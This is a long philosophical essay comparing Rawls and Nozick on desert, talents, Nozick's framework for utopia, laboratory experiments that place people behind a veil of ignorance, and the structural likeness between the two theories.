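Nozick first objects that Rawls leaves out what Jane chose to do. She may have spent years learning to program while equally gifted friends did not. Rawls had said that even the willingness to make an effort depends partly on one's abilities and upbringing. Nozick thinks that anyone who traces everything admirable about a person to outside causes will have trouble explaining why people's choices deserve the respect that Rawls's theory depends on. This is a real difficulty, though Rawls needs only the weaker claim that nobody can tell how much of Jane's success is due to effort and how much to luck.

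His main objection is that people can be entitled to things they don't deserve. The Fraser Institute's *Liberal and Socialist Conceptions of Distributive Justice* gives the example of Smith, who is born stronger or more beautiful than Jones. Smith did nothing to deserve this, but he hasn't violated any right of Jones's either. Nozick's wife chose him over other suitors, and they had no claim against him, whether or not he deserved her. His argument runs roughly as follows:

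1. People are entitled to their natural talents.
2. If they are entitled to something, they are entitled to whatever comes from it by legitimate steps.
3. Their holdings come from their talents by such steps.
4. So they are entitled to their holdings.

People don't have to deserve their talents for this to work. Nozick writes that the foundations of desert need not be deserved "all the way down". A painter can earn praise for a picture without having earned her eyesight. *History and Pattern* reads Nozick as accepting that the distribution of talents is arbitrary but denying that this makes it unjust. Nozick's own conclusion is more guarded. He says that people are entitled to their talents whether or not the distribution is arbitrary.

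Nozick also notes that "arbitrary" has two meanings. It may mean that there is no moral reason why Jane rather than someone else was born with her gift, or that her having it makes no moral difference. The first doesn't imply the second. No moral reason explains why a particular embryo had human genes, but it matters a great deal that the resulting person can think and choose. If Rawls hid every fact that is arbitrary in the first sense, the parties could not even know that they were rational. Rawls's own principle also lets talent affect incomes, since it allows higher pay for gifted people when this helps the poorest.

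These objections defeat the argument that incomes must not depend on talents because talents are undeserved. But Rawls explicitly rejects the idea that incomes should track moral desert, and he has a better reason for hiding talents. The veil is supposed to represent people as equals, and in his view they are equals because they can form a plan of life and can understand and keep to fair terms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the parties know the characteristics they share as equals in this sense and nothing that sets them apart. They may know that they are rational, because all of them are and none can use it against another. A party who knew that she was an exceptional engineer could threaten to withhold her skills until the others accepted a low tax rate, which would give her more say over the rules than they have.

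This answer does not treat talents as public property. Rawls had called their distribution a "common asset", and Nozick worried that a government might therefore tax people for abilities they don't use. Rawls later explained that by this he meant the differences among people's talents, which can complement one another, and that each person's talents remain her own. He also rejected a tax on ability itself, since it would restrict liberty. Under such a tax, a woman who could be a surgeon but wants to teach in a village school might have to take up surgery to pay.

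A Rawlsian can therefore accept Nozick's first step and question the second. Jane is entitled to her mind, but rules of property and contract determine which ways of turning it into income are legitimate. Rawls counts these rules among the basic institutions that principles of justice are supposed to assess, so he thinks nobody can use entitlements under the rules to decide what the rules should be. He also thinks it makes no sense to ask how much of her income a person would have had outside any society.

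*The Later Rawls's Critique of Libertarianism*, a Bleeding Heart Libertarians post, supports part of this from a libertarian perspective. It argues that even a society without a state would need authoritative ways to settle disputes about who owns what, because people who sincerely respect property will interpret it differently. It adds that courts and customs could supply these without a central government, so the argument shows a need for common rules but not specifically for Rawls's.

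Nozick asks why equality should be the starting point, and says that someone who chooses one cinema over another owes the second owner no justification. But he accepts that a government that treats everyone through one central process must justify differences in treatment. This concession matters more than he seems to notice, because if the law of property is such a process, as Rawls thinks, then the people who live under it may ask why it favours some of them.

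How convincing this is depends on the kind of property. Jane's income from her program may depend heavily on how long copyright lasts, and legislators can't tell from her talent whether that should be twenty years or seventy. If they choose twenty, it is hard to say that they have taken fifty years of income from her. But a man who carves a bowl from a branch on his own land seems to have a claim to it that doesn't depend on any statute, even if he needs the law's help to keep it. People behind the veil would probably agree to let him keep the bowl, but Nozick objects that they would do so because the rule suits them, not because he made it.

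## Nozick's framework for utopia

Nozick's case for letting people keep what they make depends on rights, so it is unlikely to persuade a reader who doubts that people have such rights. In the last chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he tries to argue for the minimal state again without relying on them. He begins by admitting that a state that only keeps the peace sounds dull, and asks whether anyone would fight for it.

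Philosophers have paid much less attention to this chapter than to Nozick's Wilt Chamberlain example. Robson (2024) calls the chapter "much-neglected" in *The Business of Liberty and the Liberty of Business*, which introduces a symposium for the book's fiftieth anniversary. Borders, in *Subversive Innovation*, considers it Nozick's most important contribution.

### Worlds that anyone may leave

Nozick starts by asking you to imagine the world you would most like to live in, with whatever inhabitants you choose. Each of them can do the same, so anyone who dislikes your world may leave for one of their own, and your world continues without them. A world is stable if none of its inhabitants can imagine another that they would prefer and that they think would last. Nozick uses "association" for a world that everyone may leave and "east-berlin" for one that some people may not leave.

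A world in which you ruled as a monarch and exploited everybody would not be stable, because your subjects would move to an otherwise identical world without you. Nozick then compares associations with firms that compete for workers. Suppose several associations would each gain 50 from having you as a member. If one offers you 30 in benefits, another can offer 40 and still gain, and the bidding continues until you get about 50. In a stable association, people receive what they contribute, unless all the members accept some other principle, such as equal shares.

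Nozick's model is almost the reverse of the original position. People in it know their own talents and can get better terms by threatening to go elsewhere, which Rawls designed the veil to prevent.

Nozick calls his argument intuitive and does not prove that any world would be stable, and he describes a case where none would be. If a community of n people has a total well-being of n² and divides it equally, ten members have 10 each and twenty have 20 each, so everyone always has a reason to move to a larger community. He also has to add a rule against imagining people who want above all to be your slaves, since they would never leave.

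The closest real-world equivalent of the model is a society with a wide range of communities that people can found, enter if the members admit them, reshape and leave. Nozick calls this the framework and lists several ways it falls short of the model. We cannot create the companions we want, so some communities will find too few members. Communities interfere with each other and need someone to settle their disputes. It is expensive to find out about other communities and move to them, and some communities may hide the others from their members. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Mind the Economy / Justice 79* gives the example of parents who keep their children unaware of other communities.

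Nozick also sees that if we cannot meet every condition of an ideal, meeting as many as possible may not be the best we can do. He therefore says that he will make a case for the framework, but not a conclusive one.

### Three routes to the framework

The first route starts from the differences between people. Nozick can allow that one kind of life is objectively best for each person, as long as these lives differ too much for a single kind of community to suit everyone. He can also allow that many lives tie for best. He points out that no utopian writer has all the inhabitants spend the same hours on the same activities, and asks why the reasons for variety within a community don't also count against having only one kind of community. According to Skoble, another contributor to the anniversary symposium, this pluralism has implications for Rawlsians, anarchists and socialists.

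The second route concerns trade-offs, since people who share the same values may still weigh them differently. Suppose Ann and Bob both care about quiet and company, but Ann cares twice as much about quiet and Bob twice as much about company. They rate three places out of 10:

| | Quiet | Company | Ann's weighted score | Bob's weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Village | 9 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Town | 3 | 8 | 4.7 | 6.3 |
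| Suburb | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If everyone has to live in the same kind of place, the suburb is a fair compromise, but both of them do better if Ann can choose the village and Bob the town. (This is no help if they are married to each other.)

On his third route to the framework, Nozick assumes for the sake of argument that one kind of society is best for everyone, though he thinks this is false. Someone would still have to find out what that society is like, and he thinks people and their relationships are too complex for anyone to work that out in advance.

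### Design devices and filter devices

People who use a design device work out a description of the best society and then try to build it. With a filter device, they start from many candidates and eliminate the bad ones. The result depends on where the candidates come from and on what the filter removes.

Nozick says filters are especially suitable for designers with limited knowledge. A person may know several things she would not put up with in a society but have no idea what the best one would look like. She can still use a filter to reject societies that have those things.

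The framework works as a filter like this:

1. Any group may devise a pattern of life and try to persuade others to join. Nozick mentions monks, libertines, capitalists, communists, kibbutzim and yoga ashrams, among others. Design still has a role here, since many founders will have a plan.
2. People live in the community. Nozick insists on this step and says that a computer simulation is no substitute, partly because some ideas occur to people only when they try to describe what has grown up among them.
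3. Members stay, leave, or change what they dislike.
4. Founders of later communities learn from the ones that survive, and people who have better places to live become harder to please. Both the candidates and the filter therefore improve, and Nozick expects the communities that remain after a long time to be very good.

Nozick compares this with evolution, but sees an advantage over it. People remember failed communities and can try them again when circumstances change, whereas a species cannot easily recover a mutation it has lost.

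Suppose sixty people start a village with equal incomes, commonly owned houses and a shared dinner every evening. Within three years, twenty-five of them leave. Some are sick of the dinners, while others, including the only plumber, can earn more elsewhere. The thirty-five who remain keep the equal incomes, let families cook at home and give extra holidays to people with unpopular jobs. Hardly anyone leaves after that, and ten newcomers arrive. A group from a nearby town then copies the income rule but lets members own their houses. Thirty years later, when many villagers are old and live alone, they successfully bring back the nightly dinner.

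An observer would struggle to learn much from this village alone, because its members had several reasons for leaving and poor soil may have contributed too. The observer could separate these causes by comparing fifty such villages, so Nozick's argument needs many trials and enough people willing to take part in them.

In a 1978 essay, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, Nozick noted that about 6% of Israeli adults had chosen to live in a kibbutz. He took this as a good indication of how many people would choose socialism if they also had an attractive alternative. He speculated that socialists are tempted to impose their system because they sense that few would volunteer. The figure shows that most people who could have joined a kibbutz did not want to. But someone may like equal incomes and dislike communal farming, so the share of people who join one kind of socialist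 community probably understates the demand for socialism.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick* gives Rawls's method as an example of a design device. This is only partly right, because Rawls's parties discard principles from a list, which is a kind of filtering, and leave most of the details to later stages. But they choose principles permanently without first living under any of them, so Nozick's doubts about planning are still relevant to their choice.

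### Unlibertarian communities and would-be conquerors

The framework is libertarian, but the communities inside it need not be. Their members may agree to ban certain books, restrict sexual behaviour or protect people from their own mistakes, although Nozick thinks a government may not do these things. He says that perhaps no community will choose laissez-faire.

A commune may also refuse to let a member opt out of sharing her income while she goes on living there, but Nozick thinks a nation must let its citizens opt out. His reason is that people can't avoid those who offend them in a face-to-face community, while in a nation they can. The members of a commune can also own its land jointly, which the citizens of a nation do not.

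Ordinary villages with public streets fall between the commune and the nation. Nozick asks whether a majority that may ban nudity there because it offends them may also make everyone wear a badge to prove that they have given to the poor. He says that he does not see his way through these questions and leaves them. This is a large gap, because most people live in places more like the village than like either of the other two.

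Nozick expects nearly all utopians to accept the framework eventually, since each thinks good and rational people would freely choose their favoured pattern. The exceptions are imperialistic utopians, who would force everyone into one pattern. Nozick contrasts them with missionary utopians, who only want to persuade everyone, and existential utopians, who are content if their kind of community exists for those who want it.

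If the framework may stop the imperialists because coercion is wrong, Nozick's argument is no longer independent of the moral case for liberty, which he has deliberately left out. In the Stanford Encyclopedia, Mack suggests that Nozick could exclude them for a different reason. Utopians who realize how hard it is to identify the best society should favour the procedure from which they would learn most, and that procedure does not include conquest. But Mack notices that people might learn more from a contest with no rules, because they would find out which communities can defend themselves. Mack answers that under the framework, peaceful communities also have to discover how to cooperate against aggressors.

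Bader's *The framework for utopia*, the main critical study of the chapter, gives a better answer, which starts from the idea that utopia must be best for each of its members. People's wishes about their own communities can in principle all be satisfied together, but their wishes about how others must live cannot. So imperialists may have a community run on their own principles, but they may not force it on anyone else.

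This answer does not require rights, but Bader shows that if the only test is whether all living people are in the community they prefer, a ruler could pass it by killing the discontented or brainwashing them into liking where they are. Nozick's rights forbid both, so he needs them if he wants the framework to protect people as the minimal state does.

### What Nozick predicts

Near the end of the chapter, an imaginary reader asks what it will all be like, how large the communities will be, and whether there will be big cities. Nozick replies, "I do not know, and you should not be interested in my guesses". He adds that only a fool or a prophet would try to describe the communities that would exist after 150 years. In his view, nothing would be different ten minutes after people set up the framework, and what matters is what would grow from their choices over a long time. Essential Scholars'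 *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) finds the same emphasis on process rather than end-states here as in his theory of justice.

His refusal covers only the details. He predicts that communities will vary and improve, an example of what Thiel calls indefinite optimism. They may not improve, though, because Nozick says that people under the framework are free to stagnate, and if most of them did, there would be few new communities to choose from.

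Nozick is more cautious about how to design institutions. He criticizes utopian writers for following maximax, the opposite of maximin. Maximax means choosing the option with the best possible outcome. He thinks a society built on such optimism would be too dangerous to live in. Under the framework, a failed experiment harms its own members and perhaps some neighbours, but not the whole society, though the framework doesn't limit how badly any particular person may fare.

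### Leaving, growing up and starting poor

Nozick admits that "If you don't like it here, leave" is a weaker reply than "don't join". A man who has had his friends and work in a community for thirty years is in much the same position as a citizen whose country changes its laws. As a remedy, Nozick suggests that people can sign a contract before joining that requires the community to compensate them if it later departs from an agreed structure. They can use the money to move.

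The difficulty of moving also makes it harder to learn anything from the fact that people stay. Suppose a woman rates her life at 60 in her own village and at 80 in another, but the move itself would take 30 off that rating. She stays, and her village looks stable although she thinks another is better. If a new public road reduced the loss to 15, she would go. Bader argues that a state that made moving easier might therefore come closer to utopia than a minimal one. A libertarian can reply that communities looking for members have a reason to pay for the move themselves, though they have less reason to do so for a pensioner than for a young doctor.

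A contract can also keep someone from leaving a community, if she promised to stay, perhaps because the community paid for her training. On Nozick's theory of rights she may have to keep the promise, but Bader notes that a community that holds an unwilling member isn't a utopia for her. Nozick even wrote in 1974 that a free system would allow people to sell themselves into slavery. Schmidtz (2024), who met Nozick in 1999, writes in *My Dinner with Nozick* that Nozick later changed his mind. Nozick told him that enforcing such a contract might be a way to respect someone's freedom, but that a nation could not stand for freedom and enforce it.

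Natural Rights Libertarian's *Nozick's Utopia and the Problem of Children* points out that the framework would permit highly illiberal communities and that the state would protect the right to leave them. But children never agreed to join these communities, and the right to leave is of little use to a child who has never heard of any other. Nozick agrees that children must somehow learn what alternatives exist, and he sees that a strict community may not want its children to know about a sexually free one a hundred miles away. He mentions this only as an unsolved problem.

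An official who checks what a village teaches its children is doing more than protecting people from force and fraud, which is a serious problem for Nozick's framework. Nozick forbids compulsory information programmes for adults. He also had to stipulate in his model that people could not imagine inhabitants who were bound to love the world created for them, but parents in a closed community can try to raise such children.

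The model also leaves out the cost of land, since anyone in it can create a new world just by imagining it. Suppose two hundred labourers want to start a cooperative farm on land that costs $5 million. Each of them needs $25,000, while one rich man can buy the same land for hunting without persuading anyone. If the labourers can't raise the money, the farm is never tried, and nobody learns whether it would have worked.

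Nozick could reply that people should begin from just holdings. According to *Emergence as a Moral Theory* (2024), *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* is a work of ideal theory that critics have misread as a crude defence of present inequalities. But this reply relies on his entitlement theory, which leaves the problem of past injustice unsolved. Bader observes that the framework's central authority is supposed to stop communities from seizing one another's assets, although the utopia argument does not settle who owns what.

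Some people may find that no community wants them. A woman who needs expensive care may cost any community more than its members think they gain from her presence, and the framework does not require any of them to admit her. Even if she knows which way of life would suit her, trying many communities does not protect her from being in this position. People behind Rawls's veil would want a guarantee against it, since any of them might turn out to be in her position.

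### Does ignorance lead to a minimal state?

The claim that people should try many kinds of society doesn't by itself imply that the state should be minimal. Bader reconstructs the strongest argument from the first claim to the second. Any state that does more, for instance by taxing every community to support the poor, rules out some community that somebody might want. So the minimal state is the most extensive one compatible with everyone's ideal community, whatever those ideals turn out to be.

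This sets an upper limit on the state but no lower limit, so an anarchist could use the same argument. It also describes utopia only after people have reached it. Bader argues that a larger state might sometimes do better on the way there, and that which state does best is an empirical question whose answer may vary with circumstances. Nozick concedes in a footnote that a government might achieve the best rate of experimentation by imposing heavier taxes on people who don't experiment. He prefers to leave them alone, which suggests that he cares more about their liberty than about what others could learn. Bader thinks the most charitable reading of the chapter is as further support for the argument from rights, not as an independent argument.

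Some arrangements also fail in small communities for reasons that would not apply to a whole country. Suppose a hundred villagers share their medical costs, which come to 1,000 a year, or 10 each. The twenty healthiest, who cost only 2 each, leave for a village that admits nobody who is ill. The other eighty must now pay 12 each, which gives the next healthiest a reason to leave. Economists call this adverse selection. The fund may collapse because people can leave it, even if most of them would have preferred a country where everyone belonged to such a fund.

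The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions commentators who see the framework as a federation in which a minimal state replaces the federal government. But a federation can leave room for experiments without having a minimal government. The kibbutzim that Nozick used as evidence existed in Israel, where the government taxed and regulated people far more than a minimal state would.

Someone who takes our ignorance seriously could therefore ask for a filter on the frameworks themselves. Several countries, or regions of one country, could try different frameworks, some with a guaranteed minimum income and some without, and people could move between them. Nozick allows a limited version of this, with slightly different frameworks in different parts of a country, but he insists that all of them must be voluntary because there are things people may choose for themselves that "no one may choose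 for another". This is a moral claim about liberty and does not follow from our ignorance of the best society.

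## Experiments that put people behind a veil

Nozick thinks people learn more about a society by living in it than by planning it. In a similar spirit, some social scientists study the veil of ignorance by experiment. They hide people's future income from them in a laboratory and see what they choose, rather than reasoning about what people would choose.

Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987), in *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*, tested two predictions they took from Rawls: that people behind a veil would agree unanimously on a principle for distributing income, and that they would choose the difference principle. Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, report results from 88 groups of students at universities in Manitoba, Maryland, Florida and Warsaw.

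### Choosing a rule before drawing an income

Five students came to a room and read a booklet about four principles:

- **Highest floor:** choose the distribution in which the poorest people have the most. This is a simplified version of the difference principle.
- **Highest average:** choose the distribution with the highest average income. This stands in for Harsanyi's view.
- **Highest average with a floor:** guarantee everyone a minimum income, which the group sets in dollars, and then make the average as high as possible.
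- **Highest average with a limited gap:** do the same, but limit the difference between the highest and lowest incomes instead.

The students could also propose principles of their own. After passing a short test on the material, each student practised by choosing a principle for four sets of income distributions. In the first set, the principles led to these annual incomes:

| Principle | Lowest income | Highest income | Average income | Payment to a student in the lowest class |
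|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest floor | $13,000 | $25,000 | $19,000 | $1.30 |
| Highest average | $6,000 | $30,000 | $26,000 | $0.60 |
| Highest average, floor of $10,000 | $10,000 | $35,000 | $23,500 | $1.00 |
| Highest average, gap of at most $16,000 | $12,000 | $28,000 | $20,000 | $1.20 |

The student then drew a slip from a bag. The slip put her in one of five income classes and listed what she would have received under the other principles. The averages imply that one person in ten was in the lowest class. The experimenters paid her $1 for every $10,000 of income.

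Next, the group had to agree on one principle, which would determine a larger payment. The experimenters told the students that they had prepared many distributions, but didn't describe them. The students therefore faced something close to ordinary risk in the practice rounds, but something nearer to deep uncertainty in the group decision. The discussion lasted about 25 minutes on average, and any member could ask for more time. The students voted by secret ballot, and if they could not agree unanimously, the experimenters picked a distribution at random.

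### A floor, but not the highest one

The table below shows what the groups chose. The second column covers groups whose practice rounds had lower bottom incomes and higher top incomes, and the third covers groups whose members worked for their income.

| Principle | All 88 groups | 14 groups with wider gaps in practice | 18 groups that worked for their income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average with a floor | 63 | 10 | 15 |
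| Highest average | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Highest average with a limited gap | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Highest floor | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| No agreement | 7 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 81 groups that reached a decision, 78% chose the highest average with a guaranteed minimum, and only one chose the experiment's version of Rawls's principle. The result supports Rawls's belief that people behind a veil can agree, but not his belief that they would choose his principle. The majority's choice resembles average utility with a guaranteed minimum, the rival principle he found hardest to answer.

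It counts less clearly against Harsanyi. He wanted to maximize average utility, not average income, so someone who feared poverty enough could follow his rule and still vote for a floor. She would have to be quite cautious, though, because in the table of practice incomes the highest average is best even for a person who gains the same amount of well-being from each doubling of income.

The students mostly argued about need, incentives and what people deserve to keep. One said, "It's the people at the bottom that need help", and others worried that a high floor would discourage work. In one group, a student said he was looking at society as "some kind of god" and persuaded the others to choose the highest average. Another member replied, "I just hope to hell I don't find myself on the bottom."

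Groups that agreed on a floor set it anywhere from $2,000 to $24,000 a year. The average was between $10,000 and $11,300 at each of the North American universities and nearly $20,000 in Poland. Groups whose members were more favourable to redistribution set higher floors, and this accounted for 44% of the variation. So the students' politics had little effect on which principle they chose, but a considerable effect on how high they set the floor.

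Lissowski, Tyszka and Okrasa (1991), in *Principles of Distributive Justice*, ran the Polish version of the experiment. Twelve of the nineteen groups reached agreement, nine of them on the highest average with a floor. The other seven were the only groups in the whole study that failed to agree, probably because the experimenters in Poland ended the session after the first unsuccessful vote, while the North American groups could go on talking. The highest floor came last in the Polish students' individual rankings.

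Douglas Bond and Jong Chul Park ran a similar test in Korea and the United States, where people also preferred a mixture of the two philosophers' principles to the difference principle. Other kinds of experiments have found only slightly more support for Rawls. The share of subjects who followed the difference principle was 9% in a 2005 study by Stefan Traub and colleagues and 13.7% in a 2010 study by Hannah Schildberg-Hörisch. In *Social Position and Distributive Justice*, Swope, Cadigan and colleagues used a game in which one person divides a sum of money. They found that people behind a laboratory veil were less cautious than Rawls's account suggests.

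### Weaknesses in the design

Frohlich and Oppenheimer discuss many of the weaknesses of their experiments. Their subjects were university students, who are young, come disproportionately from well-off families, and may not expect ever to be poor. It is somewhat reassuring that the students' income aspirations did not predict their choices, but Frohlich and Oppenheimer could not say whether welfare recipients or successful business owners would choose the same way.

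The small stakes are a more serious problem for a test of Rawls. He thought maximin made sense only if the alternatives might be intolerable, and in the practice round above, the best and worst floors differed by 70 cents. Frohlich and Oppenheimer tried to make the stakes feel larger by giving some students a $40 credit and telling them that the group's choice would decide how much of it each of them lost. Of the sixteen groups that did this with the ordinary practice rounds, eleven still chose a floor, five chose the highest average, and none chose the highest floor. But nobody in a laboratory risks slavery, religious persecution or a lifetime of destitution.

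The list of principles may also have helped the floor to win. The booklet left out Rawls's equal liberties and fair opportunity, so the groups judged his economic principle without the rest of his theory. The two pure principles each serve one aim, while the average with a floor appeals both to people who care about the poor and to people who care about growth. The group can also adjust the floor until everyone accepts it, which gives five people who must decide unanimously an obvious reason to choose this principle.

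The wording matters as well. The word "floor" draws attention to the minimum income, which is more attractive than the tax that pays for it. The students did notice the tax ("People have to pay for this stuff", one said). When the researchers removed every mention of justice, four of six groups still chose a floor and two chose the highest average. But the booklet for the groups that worked for their income began by telling them that lifetime income is partly the result of "genetic and social accidents", which a follower of Nozick could fairly call one side of the argument.

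It is also hard to tell how much the veil contributed, because all the groups chose behind it and there is no comparison with students who knew their income beforehand. As soon as they had read about the four principles, 57% of the students ranked the average with a floor first. That share rose to 70% after the group decision, while the share that put the highest floor first fell from 10% to 4%. Among fifty students who had a floor imposed on them without any discussion, 25 ranked that principle first before the announcement and 25 after it. Discussion therefore seems to have moved some people, but most of the support was there at the start.

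### Support after the veil lifts

Nozick argued that no pattern of incomes can survive people's free choices, and people who like a principle behind the veil may dislike it once they see how much tax they owe. Frohlich and Oppenheimer tested whether this happened in the groups that worked, whose job was to correct spelling mistakes in dense passages by the sociologist Talcott Parsons. Five corrections earned $2.50 and ten earned $13, so incomes varied a lot. When the students voted, they did not know what the job would be, so they could not tell whether they would be good at it. In each of three rounds, the experimenters taxed those above the floor to bring the others up to it.

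The researchers compared eleven groups that had chosen an income floor with ten on which they imposed one of $9,900. Of all 105 students, 68 ranked the floor principle first before the work began and 66 did so at the end. People who received transfers worked harder as the rounds went on in groups that had chosen their own rule, but less hard in groups where it was imposed. The imposed groups had neither discussed the rule nor voted on it, so the discussion rather than the vote could explain the difference.

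This is some evidence against the idea that redistribution quickly makes people resentful. But the session lasted only a couple of hours, and the students couldn't leave for a group with lower taxes, as Nozick's framework would allow.

*Justice in the Shadow of Self-Interest* (Czarnik 2006) compared what people in a Kraków experiment judged to be fair behind a veil with how they behaved when incomes were unequal and their own money was at stake. The vast majority abandoned the norm they had judged fair. This result is less encouraging than Frohlich and Oppenheimer's but compatible with it, because they collected the tax automatically and asked only whether people still liked the rule. Someone can support a tax that everybody has to pay without being willing to give the money away voluntarily. If that is common, Nozick was right that people won't keep up a pattern of distribution voluntarily,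 and Rawls was right to put his principle into standing rules.

### Saving more people or helping the worst-off

In more recent experiments, psychologists have applied the veil to particular moral problems. In the footbridge dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a man off a bridge into its path. Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, first asked some participants to imagine an equal chance of being any of the six people and to say what they would want done. From that position, their chance of surviving is five in six if the man is pushed and one in six if he is not. When then asked whether pushing the man is acceptable, these participants were more likely than others to approve.

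The same happened with a medical dilemma, a policy for self-driving cars, and a real donation that could go to a more or a less effective charity. The researchers also tested whether people were just sticking to their first answer, thinking about probabilities, or considering other people's perspectives in general, and found that none of these explained the effect.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues, in *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*, asked 414 people, and then another 1,276, whether a scarce ventilator should go to a younger or an older patient. Older participants usually opposed favouring the young, but they favoured the young when they imagined not knowing whether they were young or old themselves. This is good evidence that the exercise can reduce self-serving bias, as Rawls intended the veil to do.

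*Veil of Ignorance Increases Utilitarian Moral Judgment* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2017), an early report of this work, describes the results as contrary to Rawls's account. *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good* (Greene, Huang and Bazerman) argues that they support consequentialism, the view that the best act is the one with the best results. But the footbridge case can't decide between Rawls and the utilitarians. Someone dies whether or not the man is pushed, so maximin ranks the two options equally and only the number of deaths can break the tie. In the ventilator case, a young patient who dies has had less life than an old one, so a person who cares most about the worst-off might also save the young. Participants in the footbridge case were also given an equal chance of being each person involved, which is Harsanyi's assumption and not Rawls's.

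A study of artificial intelligence found the opposite. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, suggested asking which principles people would choose for AI systems if they did not know who they were or what they believed, and expected the answer to depend on the kind of system. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tried this with 2,508 people in five studies. Participants joined a group that harvested trees, some in dense fields and others in sparse ones. They chose between an AI assistant that would raise the group's total harvest, mostly by working in the dense fields, and one that would help the players with the sparse fields. Participants who didn't know which field they would get chose to help the worst-off more often than those who did.

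These participants faced a conflict between the total and the worst-off, which the footbridge case lacks. They also had only two options, so a person who wanted a high total with a decent minimum for everybody may have chosen the assistant that helped the worst-off as the closest match. That could explain why so many people put the worst-off first here when only one of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's 81 groups did. If Weidinger and colleagues had offered a third assistant, which brought every player up to a minimum and then worked wherever it could harvest most, more people might have chosen it than either of the other two.

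Weidinger and colleagues found that concern for fairness explained the effect of the veil, while attitudes to risk and politics did not. Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey had found much the same about risk. They gauged students' attitudes to risk by asking what they would pay for a lottery ticket with one chance in four of winning $50, and what they would accept for a ticket with one chance in three. Cautious students were no more likely to favour the highest floor. If anything, those who liked risk supported it slightly more, though the correlation was only 0.167. This matters for the dispute between Rawls and Harsanyi over decision rules because both assumed that someone behind the veil thinks about her own prospects, whereas many real people seem to treat the veil as a reminder to be fair.

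Researchers have also begun to put questions about distribution to language models. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) compares how models divide resources with what people consider fair. *Justice After Identity* (2026) suggests that a model trained on the writing of very many people reverses Rawls's device, since it has a view from many identities while his parties have a view from none, and discusses whether this leads to impartial reasoning. A model's answer would be hard to interpret as a choice behind a veil, because the model's training text probably includes Rawls's arguments and accounts of the veil experiments with people, and the model does not have to live on the income it draws.

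### What laboratory choices can prove

Frohlich and Oppenheimer think such experiments can help settle what justice is. They assume that any principle people would unanimously accept under ideally impartial conditions is just. Nobody can create those conditions, but a laboratory can approximate them, just as physicists can test laws of motion without a perfect vacuum. So a principle that people keep choosing in the laboratory has a claim to be just, and one that hardly anybody supports can presumably be rejected. The alternative, they say, is to trust a philosopher's guess about what other people would choose. They quote the philosopher R. M. Hare's complaint that the people in the original position are "replicas of Rawls himself".

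The comparison with a vacuum is the weak point, because a physicist can pump out more air and watch the results approach the prediction, but no one can gradually remove the Manitoba students' knowledge of their own values, talents and politics until they reach the original position. More importantly, Rawls uses his parties to work out which principles follow from certain reasons, not to predict what real people will do, and he specifies what the parties know and want. A student who chooses the highest average because she feels lucky has not shown that those reasons support it. Nor has a student who votes for a floor because it seems fair, since Rawls does not let the parties appeal to fairness.

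The results do less to support or undermine Nozick's theory than they do Rawls's. Most of the students divided money that the experimenters had brought and nobody had earned. Nozick had already said that people behind a veil would choose by looking at the final shares. It is more awkward for his followers that none of the eighteen groups that had to work chose the rule without redistribution, but those groups also voted before anyone had earned anything.

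Experiments can still correct the factual beliefs behind these arguments. Rawls doubted that people could agree on a principle that requires them to balance several aims, because nobody would know where to set the minimum. Nearly all of the groups that wanted a minimum named one, usually in under half an hour, although the sums varied widely between groups. Rawls also relied on claims about which principles people could live under without resentment, and the spelling experiments are a small test of one such claim. Larger and longer studies might show that the poorest members of a society with a decent floor do not feel excluded when others grow richer. Rawls's parties would have to consider this, since they are supposed to know the general facts of psychology, and he would lose one of his main arguments for preferring the difference principle.

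## What Rawls and Nozick share: Nozick's and MacIntyre's accounts

Several writers think that Rawls's and Nozick's theories are built alike or share a flaw. Nozick was one of the first. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he finds it ironic to criticize Rawls for leaving out historical principles, since Rawls's own argument describes a process and accepts whatever results from it.

### Starting points and processes

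Rawls does not derive his principles directly from other moral principles. As Nozick reconstructs it, the argument depends on a claim about principles:

1. Any principles that people would agree to in the original position are correct.
2. People in the original position would agree to Rawls's two principles.
3. So Rawls's two principles are correct.

Nozick's entitlement theory has a similar form but uses rules about holdings instead of Rawls's agreement. Each philosopher names a starting point and a process, and accepts the result "because of its pedigree, its history".

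Nozick turns this likeness into a dilemma for Rawls. He has already used the example of exam grades to argue that people behind the veil can agree only on end-state principles. If a process is good enough to justify principles, he argues, Rawls's theory is defective because it can never lead to a principle that judges holdings by the process that produced them. If a process isn't good enough, the agreement behind the veil gives Rawls's principles too little support.

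This treats processes as a single kind of thing that either justifies results or doesn't. But suppose an orchestra holds auditions behind a screen, so the judges can't see the players. The judges then can't choose a violinist because of her years of loyal service. If loyal service ought to count, the screen is a mistake, but we can't settle whether it ought to count by pointing out that auditions are a good process. Nozick's dilemma likewise gives no new reason to think that history matters to justice, and only restates that the veil is a mistake if history does matter.

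Rawls and Nozick also have different reasons for trusting their processes. Rawls has in mind free and equal citizens who disagree about religion and morality and have no shared authority to consult, so he asks what all of them could accept under fair conditions. Nozick trusts exchange because the people who trade own what they trade. Someone could accept either reason without accepting the other.

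The two processes also differ in whether anyone has to carry them out. Rawls wanted to "incorporate pure procedural justice at the highest level" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), meaning that a fair procedure makes its result fair when there is no other test of fairness. His example is a series of fair bets, which he insists people must really have placed. Likewise, the fans in Nozick's Wilt Chamberlain example must really have paid their quarters. But nobody ever meets in the original position. Rawls needs only the claim that people would agree there, which anyone can check at any time, as they could a proof.

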